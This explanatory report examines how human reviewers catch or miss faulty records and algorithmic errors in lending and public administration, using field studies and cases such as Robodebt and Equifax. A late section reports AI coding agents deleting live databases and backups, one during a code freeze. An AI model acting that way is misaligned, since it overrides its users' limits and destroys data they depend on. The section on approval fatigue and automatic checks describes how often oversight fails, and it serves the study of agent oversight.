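Officers gained mainly by lending more. Their average limit was 161,846 yuan, against the AI's 126,947, and they charged lower interest over a longer term. Under the study's assumptions, a larger loan is better if the borrower repays it. The company nearly always recovers at least its principal, because it negotiates, contacts the borrower's relatives and business associates to apply social pressure, and finally sues. A borrower whose income the lender had overstated might therefore struggle for a year and still count as a success for the officer.

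### What helped the officers and what hurt them

Chen and colleagues expected officers to add the most when they used soft information, knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put in numbers. They found such information in the officers' written comments. One officer noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayments. Another explained that a customer's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now finished.

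They also looked for circumstances in which officers might do worse. Some involve agency problems, in which an employee's interests differ from the employer's. For example, an officer might favour a borrower from the same hometown, or approve weak applications to catch up with colleagues whose progress appears on a large screen in the meeting room. Other circumstances involve algorithm aversion or fatigue. The table compares the officers' contribution to profit on loans with and without each feature.

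| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Long comments by the officer | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comments on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower from the same hometown | 5% | −1.00 |
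| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Approval just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 |

Two of these rows concern faults in the records. Customer officers may have a reason to misrepresent an application, and Chen and colleagues suggest that loan officers might visit those in remote areas less often because of the travel time. The lower contribution there might mean that some loan officers trusted files a colleague had embellished, but the study did not check whether those files contained false information.

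The row on documents is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues see a sign of algorithm aversion when an officer requests papers that the AI has already processed, such as a business permit or financial statements. But requesting the original document is also how a reviewer would find the old date in the invented loan file.

The figure of −0.48 is weak evidence that such requests are a mistake. It fell to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant when Chen and colleagues accounted for all the features at once. Officers may also ask for papers when a case already worries them for reasons not recorded in the data.

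The sample also leaves out the cases where a document check would have helped most. It contains only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law doesn't let the company keep information on rejected applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their results, since officers rarely reject a loan that the AI has approved, so the missing applications are mostly ones that both the officer and the AI rejected. That is reasonable for a study of average profit, but if an officer asks for a recent bank statement, finds that the income is out of date and refuses the loan, the sample excludes that successful check while still including the unsuccessful ones.

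In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on their default rate as well as the number of loans they approved, weighting the two equally. The disadvantage associated with hometown ties then shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 percentage points. The disadvantage in the busiest hours grew from almost nothing to 0.60 points, perhaps because careful decisions are more tiring. The company also separated the loan department from the sales side around the same time, so the new evaluation may not be the only cause. But the change suggests that a catch rate measured under one bonus scheme may not hold under another.

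### A few well-aimed overrides

An override improves a decision only if the evaluator disagrees with the algorithm when it is wrong. Wang, Zhang and Lu tested this in *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, with or without the algorithm's rationale. In all four conditions, the joint decisions were better than those made by either people or the algorithm alone.

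In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate and following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a relatively small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake, and too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

Two evaluators can catch the same share of an algorithm's mistakes and have opposite effects on accuracy. In an invented example, an algorithm decides 1,000 applications and gets 950 right. One evaluator overrides it 40 times, correcting 30 of its 50 mistakes (60 percent) and spoiling 10 good decisions, which raises accuracy from 95 to 97 percent. A second evaluator corrects the same 30 mistakes but overrides 200 decisions in total, 170 of which were correct, so accuracy falls to 81 percent.

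The evaluators chose best which recommendations to override when they noticed "algorithm self-contradiction", the study's term for factors behind a recommendation that seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. Seeing the rationale made the evaluators more selective but barely increased the number of overrides. In the FCA's trial with members of the public, by contrast, people who learned more about the algorithm found fewer logic errors. The type of explanation may matter, since Lu's evaluators used theirs to look for contradictions.

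Evaluators can catch some errors in a record when the model's rationale contradicts the application. If the rationale lists two car loans as a reason for caution and the application mentions only one car, an evaluator may look at the loans more closely. But the old income figure in the loan file wouldn't create a contradiction, and an expired consent doesn't appear in a credit model's rationale at all.

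According to Lu, the cooperation mainly reduced wrongful refusals and did not significantly increase the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. That is encouraging for applicants with a duplicate debt, who are more likely to be refused than wrongly approved. But the experiment did not separate refusals based on wrong data from those based on poor predictions.

Experiments by Balakrishnan and others offer one explanation for overrides that go wrong. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. Suppose the software estimates an applicant's monthly income at $5,000, the officer believes it is $3,000, and the officer settles on $4,000. That is too high if the applicant has just mentioned working shorter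 hours, but probably too low if the officer only has a hunch.

Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced the problem. For example, a loan officer who knows that the software reads income from the customer database and ignores the date of the pay slip could rely on its arithmetic but check the date.

### The case for full automation

Car loans provide the strongest argument for leaving people out of the decision. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams compared human and machine underwriters in a randomised experiment covering 2 million loan applications across 40 US states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the machines outperformed the people for two reasons. Human underwriters had an incentive to price loans too low to win customers, and they were worse at processing hard information (structured, verifiable data)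 in complex cases.

In a 2022 study of another small-business lender in China, Liu also found that a machine learning model did better than loan officers. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu's explanation was that the officers used fewer pieces of hard information and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

Both findings matter for an AI agent that handles whole applications. A clerk who uses only a few of the available figures will probably also compare fewer of them with each other, and so miss duplicates that software would find. An underwriter who wants to win a deal has little reason to ask for a newer pay slip. If human reviewers mainly negotiate the price, removing their review may let very few additional problems through.

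But better predictions from the available data don't mean the data are right. If a borrower's income changed last week and the data don't reflect it, processing hard information well won't help an underwriter or a model. The people and machines being compared also worked separately, so the results can't show whether a person who checked only the records would have improved the machine's decisions.

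### A slider for suppliers' credit

An earlier field experiment, reported in the working paper *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019; journal version 2020), gave lenders more freedom to depart from a model. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. The researchers worked with Credit2B to add a slider that let lenders raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to draw on their expertise and private information.

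The researchers assigned the slider at random to about half of 428 lenders, which together had almost 500,000 customers. None of the lenders knew they were part of an experiment. After the slider appeared on 30 November 2018, the increase in how far lenders departed from the recommendations was 18 percent larger among lenders with the slider than among those without it.

Lenders with the slider improved their portfolios more than lenders without it, as measured by customers' later payments and credit scores. The whole advantage came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, Costello and colleagues found no distinguishable difference between the groups, apparently because public sources had already given the model enough information about them.

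Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk but won more orders. They may have accepted the risk deliberately to sell more. Someone who judged these overrides only by credit risk would call them mistakes, even though they may have made sense for sales.

The data end in February 2019, three months after the slider appeared, so the experiment can't show whether the overrides were beneficial over a longer period. But the pattern is plausible and also appears outside lending. In a field experiment by Kesavan and others, staff at a US car parts chain could adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, profits rose by 4.92 percent on average, and products with less historical data were among those that benefited most.

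A supplier who talks to a customer every week may know that a payment dispute ended last month, even though the platform still lists it. The supplier can use the slider to correct the limit but not the record behind it, so other suppliers would still see a score based on the old information.

### When the tool itself showed wrong scores

The closest historical test of human review against faulty data comes from child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool calculates a risk score for each report from public records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a period when a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some reports.

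The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The fault arose by accident during ordinary work, so the screeners had no reason to expect a test, unlike participants in most experiments with planted errors.

The screeners also had other evidence, because the caller had just described the situation and they could look up the family's history themselves. Only the tool's calculation was wrong, and the correct data still existed. A loan officer whose database contains an old income figure is worse off, because looking it up again gives the same figure.

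A screener also didn't need to find the fault to make a good decision. Someone who judged a report mostly by what the caller said would go against a wrong score without realising it was wrong. That protects the family in that case, but it doesn't alert anyone to the broken calculation. To repair its data, an agency would have to ask why staff disagree with the score and look for a pattern.

Staff can also avoid being misled by wrong scores because they pay little attention to any score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised field experiment in college admissions with 19,545 applications. They varied the algorithm's predictions in essentially arbitrary ways, and admissions staff's decisions barely changed. This would presumably limit both the harm from faulty scores and the benefit of accurate ones. In Allegheny County, by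 contrast, the screeners changed their behaviour after they began using the tool, which makes their resistance to the wrong scores more impressive.

### Why profit and caught faults are different measures

Manual review can catch most errors and still lower a lender's profit, so the studies of profit can mislead a lender about whether review catches errors. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans of $10,000 each, and 20 of them rest on faulty records. Its officers catch 14 of the 20 and save $3,000 each time, or $42,000 in all. They also change the terms of 300 sound loans and lose an average of $200 on each, or $60,000. Their net effect is a loss of $18,000, or 0.18 percent of the amount lent.

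A researcher who measured only average profit would conclude that the lender should remove these officers, even though they caught 70 percent of the faulty files. The lender would earn more if it let them keep checking files but restricted their other changes. Conversely, officers who never open a document could raise profits because they are good at picking growing businesses.

Profit also reflects only some faults. An outdated income figure costs the lender money if the borrower defaults, but not if she cuts other spending and keeps paying. A debt listed twice can lead the lender to refuse a good borrower, and its accounts won't show the profit it would have made on her. Reading a bank account after the customer's permission has expired may even improve the lending decision, so an officer who stops it, as the law requires, probably reduces expected profit slightly.

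The studies look contradictory partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' final terms and the AI's recommendation for the same loan | Profit on approved loans |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | Joint decisions, people alone and the algorithm alone | Quality of approvals and refusals |
| Jansen, Nguyen and Shams | Human and machine underwriters | Loan performance |
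| Costello and colleagues | Lenders with more and with less freedom to adjust a model | Later payments, credit scores and sales |
| De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova | Staff who saw right and wrong scores | Whether they followed the tool |

A machine can outperform an underwriter who works alone, and a person who corrects a few of its mistakes can improve the results further. How much that person helps depends on what they know beyond the machine's data. Car buyers usually have a long credit history, and the underwriters had a reason to price loans badly. The private firms in the slider experiment left few public records, but the suppliers dealt with them regularly. The Chinese officers fall in between. They had 30 minutes of conversation while the machine had 20,000 variables, which may be why their average contribution was close to zero.

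*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank that offered customers AI-based investment advice. When a banker had the final say, the advice was no worse and not noticeably better, but customers were more willing to follow it, especially for riskier investments. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* attributes this to greater trust and describes it as good for customers, since the advice was sound.

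The same trust would be harmful if the advice rested on an old record. A borrower who knows that a loan officer approved her application may reasonably assume that somebody checked her income, and so may not check whether she can afford the payments. If the officer read only the memo, the approval has made her less careful without giving her any added protection.

A lender that already has loan officers could separate these effects without a new experiment by recording the reason for each override. An officer who writes "replaced income figure, pay slip fourteen months old" has caught a fault, while one who writes that the borrower's son will help has used soft information. Lowering the interest rate for someone from the officer's hometown may be neither. The lender could then calculate the profit from each type of change. It would still need to plant faults in some records to learn how many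 bad records its officers had missed.

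## Cases in which review was missing or a formality

Lawsuits and official inquiries sometimes expose errors that reviewers missed or that nobody was required to look for. Their records can show what a reviewer would have seen and why nobody looked. Most of the cases below involve fixed rules or human signatures, and two involve AI agents.

### Robodebt and the missing compliance officers

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme to find and recover overpaid social security benefits. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, it began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019. Software compared the income people had reported with the tax office's records. The government had matched these data for years, but before Robodebt, staff manually reviewed the most suspicious files when the data differed.

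The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax data gave annual income. If the two sources did not match and nobody had explained the difference, the agency could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

In an invented example with simplified rules, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the tax year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

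| January to June, per fortnight | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit she received | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The false debt comes to A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, although she reported her income correctly and received exactly what she was due. The tax office's annual figure was right, so this is a logic error. An officer could have found it by asking when her job ended.

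Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose another recipient earns A$300 every second fortnight and reports none of it. He receives A$75 too much in each of those fortnights, or A$975 over the year. But his income averages A$150 a fortnight, the most he may earn without a reduction, so the calculation shows no debt.

The method is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. According to ANU Reporter, he found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings and that many people received benefits for only part of a year. He wrote in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

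Compliance officers had previously used averages only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the figure was accurate. According to a passage from the commission's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the new scheme applied averages automatically unless the recipient provided other information and the agency accepted it. The predicted savings depended on reducing the officers' involvement, ideally to none. Recipients therefore had to do the checking themselves, and one told a parliamentary committee that handing over some pay slips had changed nothing.

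The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Of that, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2022). The agency deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds and sent debt collectors. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

Complaints revealed the problem early. Karen Harfield, a senior manager in the department that ran the scheme, told the commission that she had noticed growing dissatisfaction among recipients. By about September 2016, she knew that the department was averaging the income of more people than it had intended. The scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court declared, after Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The commission's 2023 report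 (preface in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

In June 2026, a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

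### Foreclosure papers that nobody read

American mortgage companies had employees sign foreclosure affidavits, but the employees often signed without reading them. In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. The company handling the loan supports the lender's case with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to know facts such as how much the borrower owes.

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that processed foreclosure documents at GMAC Mortgage. According to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*, he was supposed to check that about 10,000 foreclosures a month were accurate and legally justified, but he admitted under oath that he never read the paperwork. Working 21 eight-hour days a month, he would have had about one minute for each case. His procedure apparently followed company policy, so a more careful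 person in the same job would have changed little.

Employees at other companies worked in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes testimony from staff at J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo as well as GMAC. It uses "robo-signing" to mean having a few people sign large numbers of legal documents. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010) says that some employees backdated documents, and reports allegations that companies servicing $6.4 trillion in mortgages might have skipped required legal steps.

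The value of those mortgages doesn't show how many borrowers lost a home by mistake. Many borrowers had stopped paying, even though nobody read the affidavits in their cases. But a signer who hadn't read the file could not tell those cases from one in which the debt was wrong or the company had no right to foreclose. ProPublica reported on a case in which GMAC had no document assigning it the mortgage, and the original lender, which no longer existed, had never made one. An employee proposed filing a sworn statement that the document had existed but was lost, though it is unclear whether GMAC did. Someone with enough time to read that file could have noticed that the assignment was missing.

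Thomas Cox, a former foreclosure lawyer who volunteered at a legal aid office, questioned Stephan under oath in a dispute over a house worth $75,000. Mother Jones has published the deposition. A lawyer in another case had already questioned Stephan, but Cox's deposition brought the practice to national attention, according to emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?*. Stephan's employer, by then renamed Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states.

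Signatures on unread documents mislead a manager more than having no reviewer at all. GMAC's records would have shown that staff reviewed every case, even though a signer who reads nothing catches no errors.

### Credit disputes settled by a two-digit code

Equifax, one of the three large US credit reporting agencies, mostly automated the investigation that should follow a consumer's dispute, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). The company handled about 765,000 disputes a month. The order is a binding settlement in which Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

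For most disputes about debts, Equifax reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes and sent them, with any documents from the consumer, to the lender or debt collector that had supplied the information. The lender or collector replied with a two-digit code to keep, change or delete the entry. Equifax then usually applied the reply without review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it. Its staff did not look at most documents that consumers submitted online, which broke company policy.

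Suppose the woman in the loan example disputes the second listing of her car loan and attaches a letter showing that the first lender sold it. The first lender's software finds the account in the lender's records and reports that the entry is accurate. Equifax keeps both loans in her file. Someone could have resolved the dispute by comparing the letter with the two entries, but this process didn't require anyone to do so.

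Equifax also created duplicates itself. In March 2022, a coding error copied debt collection entries that consumers had disputed, so the same debt could appear twice in a consumer's file. The error affected 46,400 files. The company fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the copies until at least November. During the clean-up, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had produced since January 2020.

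Correct deletions did not always last either. Equifax normally blocked a deleted entry from returning only if certain fields in the new entry matched the old one exactly or almost exactly. If the debt was sold to another collector, the name on the entry changed and the entry could return. Equifax also presumed that a consumer's third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information.

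Equifax went to a jury trial in 2013 after mixing the records of two women named Julie Miller, who were the same age and had the same middle initial. Seven of the nine digits in their Social Security numbers also matched, according to vLex's *Huge FCRA Verdict Against Equifax Shows Potential Costs Of Failing To Protect*. One of them learned of the problem when a bank refused a loan she was co-signing. Inside Privacy reports that she contacted Equifax eight times over two years without getting the errors fixed. Equifax had a special procedure for mixed files and admitted that it should have done more to apply it to her case. The jury found that the company had violated the law negligently and wilfully.

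More recently, Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan in her credit file. Her credit score fell by about 85 points. She sent the agencies documents, eventually including a letter from the loan's account manager saying she did not owe the money. All three agencies had told her they had verified the debt as hers, according to ProPublica, and she sued them in January 2026. The agencies had the evidence, but it apparently did not change the result.

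Staffing may explain part of this. ProPublica reports that TransUnion, the third large agency alongside Equifax and Experian, had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items in 2021. If those workers had examined every item themselves, each would have had to review about 890 a day, at roughly 32 seconds per item. Software handled much of the work, so this isn't how long an actual review took, but the workers could give little attention to individual items. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

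Experian is still fighting a similar case in court. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleged that Experian accepted lenders' replies even when they were illogical on their face. The agency has since replaced that complaint with a second version, which again accuses Experian of relying too heavily on lenders. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, in October 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, and the parties have since been gathering evidence. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

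Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints sent through the CFPB in consumers' favour in 2024, but less than 1 percent in 2025, according to ProPublica's analysis. More accurate credit files can't explain a drop that large in one year. The credit reporting agencies say that credit repair companies file many illegitimate complaints, while ProPublica links the drop to weaker enforcement.

### A score calculated from the wrong date

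Another Equifax error from 2022 would have been almost impossible for a loan officer to catch. From 17 March to 8 April, a code change caused some scoring models to use a fixed date instead of the current one. Calculations based on how long ago a borrower had missed a payment could therefore be wrong, even if the payment history was right.

According to the CFPB's order, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 of them the difference was 25 points or more. In total, about 4 million people had misreported scores. Manins (2026) reports in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* that Equifax agreed to pay this larger group $100 million while denying that it had broken the law. The group's lawyers asked a judge to approve the settlement in August 2026.

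Equifax said the error did not affect any information in credit reports. If so, an officer who carefully compared the accounts in a report with the borrower's documents would have found nothing wrong. The score itself would not have helped, because a wrong score of 655 looks as plausible as a correct score of 680. Unlike the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, the officer may have little other evidence to check the score against.

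Equifax itself was in a much better position to find the error. It could have calculated a few hundred scores before and after the code change and compared them. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into a live system.

### Accounts that customers never asked for

Employees who handle cases can also act without a customer's consent. In July 2022, the CFPB fined U.S. Bank $37.5 million because employees had accessed customers' credit reports and used their personal data to open accounts without permission. The bank had set sales targets and rewarded staff for selling more products to existing customers.

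The customers could have said what they had agreed to, but nobody had asked them. A second employee who reviewed only the application would have seen a real customer, correct personal details and an ordinary credit check. Customers could discover the account later from a letter, a card or a fee. The CFPB concluded that the bank had known about the practice for more than a decade, so the problem in this case was less a lack of information than a failure to act on it.

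An agent that opens accounts could have the same problem even if it had no sales target. If an employee has ticked the "customer agrees" box, the record is complete and the agent has no reason to stop. Asking the customer directly to confirm would provide better evidence than checking the form again.

### Two agents that deleted company databases

PocketOS provides software to car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which held the live data its customers depended on, along with the backups. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*.

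The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. It reports a 30-hour outage but not the number of rental customers affected. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, made the incident public in a post on X. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent deleted the database and the backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

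The data were not stale or duplicated. The agent did not decide loans, but like a lending agent, it could make changes that took effect at once. A person watching the screen could hardly have read the request and stopped it in nine seconds. If the system had paused for approval and named the database and its backups, a developer would probably have refused.

In a similar case nine months earlier, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The system was under a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems. Lemkin had therefore already decided against such changes, but the freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to delete data. Another instruction to leave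 the database alone might have failed in the same way.

Both founders found out quickly because the data were gone, whereas a false "income verified" entry could go unnoticed for months.

### Where another reviewer would have helped

The cases need different remedies, depending on who looked at the decision and what that person could see.

| Case | Review before the harm | What could have exposed the error |
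|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mostly none | Pay slips or dates of employment |
| Foreclosure affidavits | A signature without reading | The loan file |
| Equifax disputes | Mostly an automatic exchange of codes | Documents the consumer had sent |
| Equifax scores | No review of the loan file could show the error | A test of the calculation |
| U.S. Bank accounts | The employee at fault handled the application | Confirmation from the customer |
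| PocketOS | Apparently none before the deletion | The request to delete the data |

Robodebt and PocketOS come closest to having no reviewer. In both, an ordinary employee could have recognised the mistake if the system had stopped and shown the right information. Robodebt would have needed many more officers, since each debt required questions about a particular person's work, whereas PocketOS needed someone to look at one request. A company can review rare, destructive actions even when it has too few staff to read every file.

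The foreclosure signers and the staff who handled credit disputes lacked time, evidence or both. Adding another signature at GMAC would not have helped, because the second signer would also have had only a minute and would not have read the file. Equifax often already had the consumer's evidence, so it needed a process that gave the documents to someone who could overrule the lender. Staff also needed permission to treat a third complaint as a sign that the first two answers might have been wrong.

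Even a careful review of each loan would not have caught the incorrect Equifax scores. A reviewer would also have missed the problem with the U.S. Bank accounts if they read the application without contacting the customer. A lender that added a reviewer after every failure would waste money in cases like these. Equifax needed to test its code, and U.S. Bank needed to check applications with its customers and change its sales targets.

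These cases show how failures happen, but not how often. They are not a random sample of automated decisions, and most became public only because someone sued, complained or lost a database. The totals can also mislead. Robodebt's 400,000 people came from one rule applied repeatedly, so the number reflects the size of the scheme more than the frequency of such rules. It is unknown how many foreclosure affidavits contained a false amount, and the 46,400 Equifax files with duplicates come from a single coding error.

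Errors are also more likely to become public when they hurt someone who has a reason to object. A person who receives a false debt notice or loses a loan may complain, hire a lawyer or write to a regulator. The woman in the invented loan file got her loan, so she has little reason to do any of these.

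## How people supervise agents, and how well agents check records themselves

Software engineers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. A loan officer who oversees an agent faces similar choices about what to let it do and how closely to check its work, but the officer's mistakes take much longer to show.

### What developers do when they oversee an agent

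*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the participants worked at Microsoft. All but one participant used agents for professional work several times a week.

Oversight began before the agent did anything. Some developers wrote standing instructions for it, and one kept a list of things it must never delete. Others left the default settings unchanged, and one used an agent that another team had set up. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces they could test separately.

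Developers mostly left the agent alone while it ran. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked usually skimmed it. They tended to notice trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. Stepping in did not work well either. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

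Developers did most of their checking after the agent had done the work, and how thoroughly they checked depended on the stakes. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction meant more reading, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code while fixing the problem.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to get through this work, each with a fairly obvious equivalent in the invented loan file.

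| Developer's shortcut | What a loan officer might do |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a true account of what it did | See "verify income" in the plan and assume the agent checked the date of the pay slip |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | See a ratio under 40 percent and assume the income is right |
| Skim the output for anything odd | Glance at $5,200 a month, which looks like an ordinary income |
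| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Assume the agent followed the rules on bank data because the officer doesn't know them |

Relying on tests makes the most sense in programming, because a developer can run the code and see what it does. One participant argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. But the lender's ratio check only shows whether the numbers in the file meet the limit, and the old income figure passes.

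Another participant gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Comparing answers may expose an error that only one agent makes, but not one that comes from a record both agents read.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, but the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study in arguing that oversight wears down the people who do it. Passi worked on both papers, so the study isn't independent support for that argument, and interviews from a single summer can't show a decline over time.

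The participants were also heavy users at mostly well-resourced companies, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. With longer tasks, they might have had to watch more closely.

### Approval requests and interruptions

Usage logs record what people did, which may differ from what they tell an interviewer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such data for its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

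Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user has caught an error. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

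The agent can also stop and ask the user for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking could help with record faults, but only if the agent recognises that it is uncertain. The invented loan file looks routine, so the agent may not ask about it.

By the summer of 2026, many users had turned off at least some approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

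Users approved 97 percent of the requests they saw to run individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because it also depends on how many requests deserved approval.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97 percent. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random without reading them also approves 97 percent, but stops only about one of the dangerous ones. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent.

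Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which shows that they are willing to disagree with the agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes. But a developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the gap between the two rejection rates doesn't measure attention either.

To measure how much attention people pay to approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so the researchers knew which request was bad. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it.

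Testers also became less attentive as requests accumulated. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A lender's staff could reach 50 requests in a morning if they had to approve every step an agent takes.

These people had no codebase of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which lets its product run longer without interruption. Even so, catching only 13.6 percent of commands chosen to be obviously dangerous is a poor result. Greater caution on real projects would have to raise that rate about fivefold to match the 70 percent of the invented lender's staff.

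The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests wear people out but points out that the check still let 11 percent through. The human testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding their review would have helped very little. They would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's.

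Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm is overall.

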